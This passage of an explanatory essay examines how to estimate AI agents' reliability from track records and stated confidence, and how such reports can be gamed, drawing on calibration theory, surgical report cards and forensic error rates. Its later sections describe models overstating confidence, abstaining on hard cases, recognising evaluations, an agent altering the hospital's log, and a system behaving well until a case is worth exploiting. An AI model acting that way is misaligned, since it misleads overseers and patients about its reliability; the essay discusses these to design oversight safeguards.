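where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success falls on longer tasks. With a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes and an illustrative b of 0.6, an agent would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 28% of tasks that take a person 24 hours.

The hospital could fit h and b to its own log, which takes far less data than keeping a separate record for every type of task. But someone has to estimate beforehand how long a task would take a human, and people often underestimate this, as Kahneman's textbook team did. Two tasks of equal length can also differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

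### When the model changes

Agents change faster than most clinical tools. Mantell and Stewart report that, in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of attempts at its basic difficulty. In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* put the growth of time horizons at about tenfold a year. At that rate, with the same b of 0.6, if the latest agent completes a task half the time, the latest agent six months later would complete it 67% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

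Models can also improve by different amounts. If Epoch kept the same tasks and requirements from October to November, Claude Fable gained 17 points between versions 5.1 and 5.2, while OpenAI's newer model scored the same as its predecessor. A site therefore couldn't have corrected both models' old records by adding the same number of points.

Suppose the hospital's old agent failed at 30 of 200 tasks, and the new version has failed at one of its first 20. The hospital could estimate the new failure rate in several ways:

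| Option | Calculation | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole record | 31 of 220 | 14% | The update changed nothing |
| Restart the record | 1 of 20 | 5% | Old results are irrelevant |
| Count each old case as a tenth | 4 of 40 | 10% | The new rate is fairly close to the old one |
| Rerun a fixed local test | 5 of 40 | 12.5% | The test resembles current work |
| Pool results from other sites | 60 of 1,000 | 6% | Other sites have similar tasks, tools and judges |

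Restarting the record when the model changes assumes the least, but it leaves very little evidence. One failure in 20 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. If vendors replace models every few months, a site with few tasks may never build a long record for any of them.

Discounting keeps some of the old evidence, and the hospital can set the discount from experience. If earlier updates typically moved the failure rate by about 8 percentage points in either direction, the usual pooling formula gives the old record a weight of about 20 cases, however long it is. The tenth in the table comes from this calculation. A gradual discount suits slower changes, such as shifts in the kind of work, but reacts slowly to an abrupt change of model. If a case loses half its weight after every 100 further tasks, the record never counts for more than about 290 equally weighted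 tasks.

A fixed test compares versions efficiently because both attempt the same tasks. Suppose the old version failed at 12 of the 40 tasks, and the new one completed eight of those but failed at one that the old version had completed. Two equally good versions would produce such an uneven split only about 4% of the time. The test is weaker evidence about ordinary work because it is harder than the hospital's usual tasks, as the old version failed at 30% of the test tasks but only 15% of its real ones. Agents may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested.

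The set of tasks must also stay the same for average scores to be comparable over time. Epoch removed a simple chart task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and that work is now partly automated. Dropping tasks that models have mastered keeps a test challenging, but it lowers the best models' average score. A site that wants to detect a decline should keep some easy tasks, because an update can break things that used to work.

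Pooling results is the quickest way to get a large record for a new version. Ge and colleagues found that the abilities of a model and a scaffold roughly add up, so it's possible to predict how a new pair will perform from the results of each in other pairs. These predictions had an AUROC of 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.85 for assigning each task its average success rate. The method doesn't work for a model or scaffold with no results, and Ge and colleagues caution that it may fail as developers train models for particular scaffolds.

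This outside evidence quickly becomes less useful as local test results accumulate. For 30 combinations that Ge and colleagues held back, the estimate from other combinations was about as accurate as testing the agent on ten random tasks. Once the agent had been tested on about 40 tasks, adding that estimate made little difference. The outside results came from the same benchmark, so results from hospitals with different work would probably be less informative than ten local tasks.

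### Tasks that no earlier version attempted

An agent's overall failure rate can rise even as the agent improves, if staff start giving it new kinds of work. Suppose an old version did only easy tasks and failed at 10% of them. The new version fails at 5% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones, and staff now give it equal numbers of each. Its overall failure rate is 15%, although it fails at easy tasks half as often as the old version did. Sorting the log by expected human time would reveal this improvement, but the log would have no earlier results to compare for the hard tasks.

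Predictions from task features become less accurate in this situation. When Ge and colleagues trained their predictor on three benchmarks and applied it to SWE-bench Pro, its best AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.57 for predictions from each model's average success rate. A method fitted to results from all four benchmarks reached 0.91. Ge and colleagues describe predictions from task features as a coarse first estimate. The hospital could use these predictions to decide which new tasks to try first, and have people check all the results until it has a record for that kind of work.

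### Shared records and copies of one model

Small sites would gain most from a shared record, but the record has to identify the agent that produced each result. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose identifiers for individual instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session, each linked to information that others can look up. They compare these to aircraft identifiers, which pick out one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other aircraft of that type. ERC-8004, a draft standard from 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, proposes public registries for agents' identities, feedback from their clients and independent checks of their work.

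Client feedback, like a user's sign-off, can miss silent defects. If clients miss them as often as the people in *Looks Fine to Me* did, an agent can earn excellent ratings for faulty work. A law firm and a hospital may also rate agents by different standards.

Identity is harder to define for agents than for people. An employee's good record is a reason to give that person the next task. But if one of 1,000 copies of an agent does well, any other copy with the same model, scaffold and memory would have had the same chance of success, so the result should count toward a shared record for all copies with that configuration. Keeping a separate record for each copy would split the evidence into tiny samples, while keeping one record under the product's name would mix versions, because the operator can replace the model without changing the name.

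Copies also stop being interchangeable when they accumulate different experience. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models that had done an earlier task with a tool that then changed. This out-of-date experience lowered their success rate by 54 points, to 46%. The agents read back the stored result after their first change in only 30% of attempts, though doing so could have revealed the problem. When researchers instead gave them a written history in which the earlier agent had checked its work, they made that check in 84% of attempts and succeeded in 88%. A shared record should therefore note whether an agent keeps a memory of past tasks, and a test of fresh copies may be a poor guide to how copies perform after months at a site.

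A track record shared by many copies of an agent can look stronger than it is, because the copies' errors may be correlated. If 1,000 copies each do one task in the same week, a faulty tool can affect them all. With a correlation of just 0.05 between any two copies' errors, the usual correction is to divide 1,000 by 1 + 999 × 0.05, which is about 51. The 1,000 results then contain about as much information as 20 independent ones, so a shared record should also give the number of weeks and sites that the results came from.

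## How each kind of report can be gamed

Gaming a reliability report means improving the reported figure without becoming more reliable. Anyone who gains from being believed has a reason to game either stated confidence or a track record. Economists and statisticians have worked out in theory how a forecaster can game stated probabilities. Practical evidence on gaming track records comes from surgery and forensic science, where published error rates affect careers and court cases.

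### Overstating confidence, and hiding it

Suppose that doctors at the fictional hospital act on an alarm only if the system reports at least 80% confidence, and that the vendor earns a fee for each alarm they act on. If an alarm has a 65% chance of being right, the vendor earns nothing when the system reports 65% but earns the fee when it reports 80%. The exaggeration would show up in a log of many alarms, because fewer than 80% of the alarms reported at 80% confidence would turn out to be right.

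There is a way to collect the fee and still pass that check. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study an expert who gains when a decision-maker follows her advice, such as a financial analyst who earns commission on one asset. The decision-maker compares her stated probabilities with the observed frequencies and stops listening if they don't match. An expert who knows the true probabilities can still merge strong and weak cases under one figure. Here are three ways to report 200 alarms, of which 100 have a 95% chance of being right and 100 have a 65% chance:

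| Report | Alarms acted on | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful: 95% or 65% | 100 | Yes | 0.138 |
| Overstated: 95% or 80% | 200 | No | 0.149 |
| Merged: 80% for every alarm | 200 | Yes | 0.160 |

The merged report passes the calibration test and earns the vendor twice as many fees as the truthful one, but it has the worst Brier score of the three reports. A test of calibration alone would therefore reject the overstated report and accept the merged one, which is less informative.

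Jain and Perchet prove that merging is all an expert can do while staying calibrated. This gives the decision-maker some protection, because following calibrated forecasts is at least as good in the long run as taking the same action every time. But that protection is weak. If acting and waiting are equally good for the hospital at 80%, doctors who follow the merged report do no better than doctors who ignore every alarm. The result also assumes a heavy penalty for failing the calibration test. If the penalty is light, the expert may prefer to exaggerate and fail.

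### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A system rewarded only for calibration doesn't need to know much. Suppose that it rains on alternate days. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in such a place:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Rain | Dry | Rain | Dry | | |
| Forecaster A | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
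| Forecaster B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only A's forecasts help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. B still needs to know that it rains half the time, but a forecaster can become calibrated without even that knowledge. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a procedure using only past forecasts and outcomes can become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because they thought the result "cannot be true".

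The procedure has to choose some of its forecasts at random. Otherwise, an opponent who controls the weather could predict each forecast, then make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry whenever it is 50% or higher. Every forecast would be wrong by at least 50 percentage points, however much past data the procedure used.

Now suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 51%. The opponent may know about the coin but has to choose the weather before it lands, so it rains about equally often under either forecast. Both forecasts are nearly right if it rains about half the time, and the forecaster can move to a higher pair if it rains more often.

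The short proof in Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, a survey of this research, turns the idea into a game between the forecaster and the weather:

1. Allow the forecaster only a limited set of figures, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on.
2. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, including any random choices in it, but not how those choices will turn out. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest allowed figure. Over enough days, this keeps the calibration error small.
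3. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player in this position also has a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of them, without knowing which one the opponent will use.

The guarantee can take a long time to apply. *Calibrated Forecasts* shows that N³ periods are enough to bring the calibration error down to 1/N or less. With one forecast a day, that means 1,000 days for an error of 10 percentage points and a million days for 1 point. In a hospital, where patients aren't trying to defeat the system, reporting the running average would usually achieve calibration much sooner.

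The theorem also fails if the outcome can depend on the forecast. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) points out that nobody can guarantee calibration when another person sees the forecast before deciding whether the event will happen. Doctors who treat a patient because of a sepsis alarm have partial control of this kind over the outcome, so even an honest system may look miscalibrated.

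### Which tests an ignorant forecaster can pass

Checking calibration separately on odd and even days would catch Forecaster B, since it always rains on odd days and never on even ones. But if the weather alternated between two dry days and two wet ones, a constant forecast of 50% would pass both checks. Adding a check on days that follow two dry days would catch it.

Adding checks doesn't solve the problem in general. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a 2003 proof that an ignorant forecaster can eventually satisfy any list of such checks, even an infinite list of every check a computer could carry out. The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved a broader result, also in 2003. It covers every test that gives a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and almost always passes someone who states the true probabilities. For each such test, an ignorant forecaster can pass just as reliably by using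 a randomised procedure. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a secret test is equivalent to a random choice among known ones.

Researchers have escaped this result by changing its assumptions. The survey describes several ways:

| Change to the test | What happens to an ignorant forecaster |
|---|---|
| Inspect the forecasting program, including what it would have predicted after events that never happened, and never give a final pass | It fails eventually, but this can take extremely long |
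| Include outcomes that are very hard to compute, such as the factors of large numbers | Passing would take an unrealistic amount of computing |
| Allow only patterns that a forecaster can learn, and make it name a date by which it will have learned enough | It fails |
| Compare two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities | The test can identify the informed one |

Comparison is the most practical of these for an overseer, but two forecasters who both lack knowledge can each pass a comparative test. An overseer can use the Brier score to rank two systems on the same cases, but can't use it to certify one system alone because nobody knows the best score the cases allow.

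Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, judge a forecaster's expertise by how well the figures sort the cases, since anyone can achieve calibration. They also analyse a simple correction that replaces each stated figure with the average outcome so far in the cases given that figure. This is recalibrated confidence, updated after every case. An overseer who applies it doesn't need to reward the system for calibration. But the correction can't separate cases to which the system gave the same figure, so the 200 alarms given 80% would stay at 80%.

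### What happened when states published surgeons' death rates

A track record depends on which cases it includes. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. Supporters expected patients to choose better surgeons and weak hospitals to improve, while sceptics expected surgeons to turn away patients who might die.

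Sceptics feared that surgeons could improve their reported death rates by declining very ill patients, even if more patients died as a result. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 ordinary patients, of whom 2 die, and on 20 very ill patients, of whom 3 die. The death rate is 5 in 120, or 4.2%. If the surgeon declined the very ill patients, the rate would fall to 2%. But if 6 of those 20 then died without surgery, total deaths would rise from 5 to 8.

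Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this pattern in the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere, and they followed both bypass patients and people who had had a heart attack. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack, so a change among bypass patients alone would suggest selection. The researchers measured earlier illness mainly by hospital spending in the year before admission. Between 1990 and 1994, average spending changed as follows:

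| Patients | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | +8.5% | +9.4% | +8.6% |
| Bypass surgery | −7.0% | +0.1% | −1.6% |

After further adjustments, bypass patients in the two states had become about 4% to 5% less ill relative to bypass patients elsewhere, while heart attack patients had not. This is consistent with a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the published rates.

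The consequences were worst for heart attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year. The report cards raised their rate of readmission with heart failure by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Their death rate rose significantly under one assumption about when New York's reports took effect, but not under another. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and benefited slightly.

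Earlier studies of New York, by Hannan and others in 1994 and Peterson and others in 1998, had concluded that quality improved dramatically. Dranove and colleagues found the same apparent improvement when they counted only patients who had surgery, with deaths within a year falling by about 1 percentage point. They attribute this to surgeons operating on healthier people, a change that could be seen only by also counting those who did not have surgery.

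That doesn't rule out real improvement as well. Other researchers found that a poorly rated hospital changed its care and that highly rated ones gained patients. Dranove and colleagues found that more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals. They caution that their data cover at most the first four years and that the long-run benefits may be large. *Do surgeons strategically select patients…*, a 2012 post on the blog Healthcare Economist, cites later work by Chen and Meinecke as finding both selection and better quality when the reports were public.

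Only New York and Pennsylvania published such rates, so something else that changed there could explain part of the result. When the researchers compared the two states only with their neighbours, the harm to sicker patients was smaller, at about 1.5 percentage points for heart failure. The harm remained when they allowed for an existing trend in the two states. The evidence for selection is therefore strong, but the overall harm it caused is less certain.

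Risk adjustment didn't stop surgeons from selecting patients, partly because surgeons know more about their patients than the database, which may list diabetes but not its severity. Declining a very ill patient can also be safer for the surgeon even when the adjustment is right on average, because a few unlucky deaths can sharply raise the death rate of a surgeon with few cases.

### Inconclusive answers in forensic science

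Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them. They can answer "identification", "elimination" or "inconclusive", and courts want to know how often they are wrong. *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014) tested 218 examiners. Each received five sets of cartridge cases in which every case came from the same gun and ten in which one case came from a different gun.

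Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, discuss a harder test from 2023, in which none of the questioned bullets came from the known gun. The table shows how the error rates in both tests depend on how inconclusive answers are treated. It leaves out one very easy bullet from the 2023 test.

| Inconclusive answers count as | 2014, different guns | 2014, same gun | 2023, different guns |
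|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 22 of 2,178 (1.0%) | 4 of 1,090 (0.4%) | 161 of 840 (19%) |
| Left out of the total | 22 of 1,443 (1.5%) | 4 of 1,079 (0.4%) | 161 of 433 (37%) |
| An error | 757 of 2,178 (35%) | 15 of 1,090 (1.4%) | 568 of 840 (68%) |

An expert witness could truthfully report an error rate of 1% or 35% from the same 2014 study of firearms examiners, depending on whether "inconclusive" answers count as errors. In that study, 45 examiners answered "inconclusive" to all ten comparisons of different guns, so they could not make a false identification. They may not have been gaming the test, because all the guns were the same model and some participants believed that this prevented them from ruling out a match.

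Examiners can also lower their error rate by calling more comparisons inconclusive. *How to make better forensic decisions* describes the "inconclusive" option as a gap between two thresholds, one for identification and one for elimination. Widening the gap removes the hardest comparisons from the conclusive answers, so the error rate among the remaining answers falls even if the examiner's skill hasn't changed.

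Researchers disagree about how to count inconclusive answers. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, count them as neither errors nor correct answers. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, agree that an inconclusive answer can't be false because it makes no claim, but they also report how often examiners reached the truth. The 228 examiners in their study were right in more than 99% of their conclusive answers. When inconclusive answers are included in the total, the examiners correctly ruled out a match for only 63.5% of the pairs from different guns. Scurich and Albright argue that "inconclusive" can be a mistake when the marks are clear enough to support a conclusion.

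Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* that a method that answers "inconclusive" every time has an error rate of zero and is useless. They recommend publishing how often each of the three answers occurs when the gun is the same and when it is different. This is the best way to resolve the dispute, because readers can then calculate whichever rate suits their question. A juror who hears "identification" needs a different rate from a laboratory manager who wants to know how often examiners reach a conclusion.

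The people who run the tests have incentives too. According to Scurich and Albright, the president of the company behind the 2023 test has acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier. The company scored "inconclusive" as correct in 2023, partly because trial runs had produced that answer, even though the guns were different.

Examiners may also answer differently when they know they are taking a test. Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center has slipped mock evidence into its ordinary casework, and it gives staff a gift card if they spot a test. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports an analysis of the results in which examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they had recognised the test. This result is suggestive at most, because only a few examiners took part, other researchers dispute the conclusions, and the journal that published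 the analysis has opened an investigation.

### The same methods applied to AI

An AI system's track record is open to all of these methods. The fictional figures below show how each one could make a record look better:

| Method | Reported figure | Fuller figure |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the reference class afterwards | 4% errors in patients over 75 | 9% in all patients, 20% with portable machines |
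| Leave cases out | 8 errors in 190, after dropping ten "unsuitable" images | 18 errors in 200 |
| Abstain on hard cases | 2% errors in the cases answered | Half of all cases not answered |
| Influence whoever judges the outcome | 9 of 200 readings overturned by radiologists who saw the AI's answer first | 18 of 200 overturned by radiologists who did not |
| Do well on small cases first | 5 errors in 1,000 tasks | 5 errors in the 10 most important tasks |

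A vendor can make a system look more reliable by choosing the class of cases after seeing the results, even if the classes are meaningless. If a system is wrong 9% of the time and the vendor divides 200 cases at random into 20 groups of ten, about eight of the groups will contain no errors. The vendor can report an error rate of zero by finding a description that fits one of those groups.

Scurich and Albright describe a European forensic study of firearms casework in which a second examiner checked the first one's conclusion. The odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know that conclusion. The study couldn't establish which examiner was right, but it is a reason to distrust a low rate of overturned AI readings if the radiologists saw the AI's answer first.

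Good results on small cases can conceal a large risk. Foster and Vohra note in their survey that fund managers can use derivatives to look good for long periods while hiding the risk of a very large loss. A strategy with a 1% chance of ruin each month has an 89% chance of surviving a year and a 55% chance of surviving five, so most clients would see an excellent record until the loss came.

Trivial cases can also hide overconfidence. Suppose a system states 90% confidence in 30 important cases and gets 18 right, or 60%. It states the same confidence in 120 trivial cases and gets 117 right. In total, it gets 135 out of 150 right, or 90%, so the system looks perfectly calibrated in the log.

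### Gaming by people and gaming by the model

Developers and sites control the record of past errors. They can choose the reference class, drop cases, set the alarm threshold, select the test and hire the auditor. They have familiar motives to misreport, such as sales, reputation and legal liability, and contracts or regulators can penalise them if they do.

A model usually controls only its own answers. It can overstate its confidence, abstain on hard cases or write a persuasive explanation that makes a reviewer less likely to object. It can do this without planning to. If training rewards answers that people accept, the model will favour whatever makes people accept them, including unjustified certainty. A fine gives the developer a reason to fix the problem, but the model's behaviour changes only if the developer changes the training. An AI agent with access to the hospital's files might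 also be able to alter the log, which is a reason to keep the log where the agent can't write to it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models often recognize when they are being evaluated. A model's error rate in tests may therefore differ from its error rate in ordinary use.

### How far the safeguards work

The table gives a judgment of whether each safeguard would expose each kind of gaming:

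| Kind of gaming | Classes fixed in advance | Complete independent log | Random blind audits | Abstentions counted | Adjustment for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstating confidence | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Merging strong and weak cases | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Choosing the class afterwards | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Leaving cases out | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
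| Abstaining on hard cases | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Influencing the judge | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Doing well on small cases first | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Behaving differently in tests | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |

Fixing the classes in advance prevents a vendor from searching for a flattering one. It can also reveal that strong and weak cases have been merged, if they fall into different classes. If the classes separate important cases from trivial ones, a vendor can't hide 12 serious errors among 117 easy successes. But the class of important cases may be too small to establish much, and a fixed list can miss a group that nobody thought of. A hospital can add a class later if it labels the result as provisional and checks it on new cases.

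A complete log has to record each answer and its stated confidence before anyone knows the outcome. An independent party should keep it and compare it with another source, such as the X-ray system's own count of alarms. Suppose the system raised 215 alarms and the log contains 200, with 18 errors. The error rate is then between 8% (if all the missing alarms were right) and 15% (if all were wrong). Publishing that range gives the vendor a reason to find the missing cases. The log can't correct a wrongly recorded outcome or recover information that a system merged into one figure.

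To check the outcomes in a random audit, a radiologist who doesn't know the system's answer re-reads randomly chosen images, including those that nobody questioned. If 3% of the accepted readings contain hidden errors, an audit of 100 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one error.

Houston's staff struggled to make mock evidence that looked real, and one examiner recognised a test by the smell of the gun. Selecting real cases after the system has answered also avoids this problem, because the audit needs no mock evidence and the model has no way to detect which answers will be checked. The model might still behave differently if it can identify a whole category of cases that auditors never examine, so the selection has to cover every kind of work.

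Counting abstentions shows how much of the work a system leaves to others, but whether abstaining reduces total errors depends on how accurate those others are. Suppose one system answers all 200 cases and makes 18 errors, while another answers 120, makes 4 errors and passes the other 80 to radiologists. If the radiologists are wrong in 10% of those 80, the second arrangement produces 12 errors in total, fewer than the first, but at 25% it produces 24. Treating every abstention as an error would be a poor solution because it would reward guessing.

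Adjusting for difficulty reduces the advantage of seeking easy cases, as it does in forecasting tournaments. The surgical report cards show that this adjustment is weak when it relies on recorded characteristics. It is better to have doctors or another AI system judge the same cases, because their results reflect difficulties that no database records. This comparison can also reveal merged cases if the second system separates good alarms from bad ones and the first does not. It can't account for patients the hospital turned away before either system assessed them.

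### What no safeguard covers

Even together, the five safeguards do not rule out a system that performs well until a case is important enough to exploit. Until such a case occurs, the record will contain no warning, even if the log is complete, the audits are blind and every figure is correct. Foster and Vohra connect the limits of testing with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called a thing "grue" if people observe it to be green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald seen before that date is both green and grue. A clean record likewise fits both a reliable system and one that is reliable only up to a certain date or sum of money.

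Some outcomes also stay unknown. Real criminal cases usually have no answer key, and early treatment in a hospital can prevent the illness that an alarm predicted. An audit can then only check whether a second reader agrees. If that reader was trained on the same images or in the same tradition, both may make the same mistake.

It is also hard for log keepers and auditors to stay independent, because someone has to pay them. If vendors do, the pressure that made proficiency tests easier could affect AI audits too. More measurement can't remove these risks. An overseer can limit the damage by restricting how much depends on any one decision, and by requiring separate approval when the stakes are higher than any in the record.
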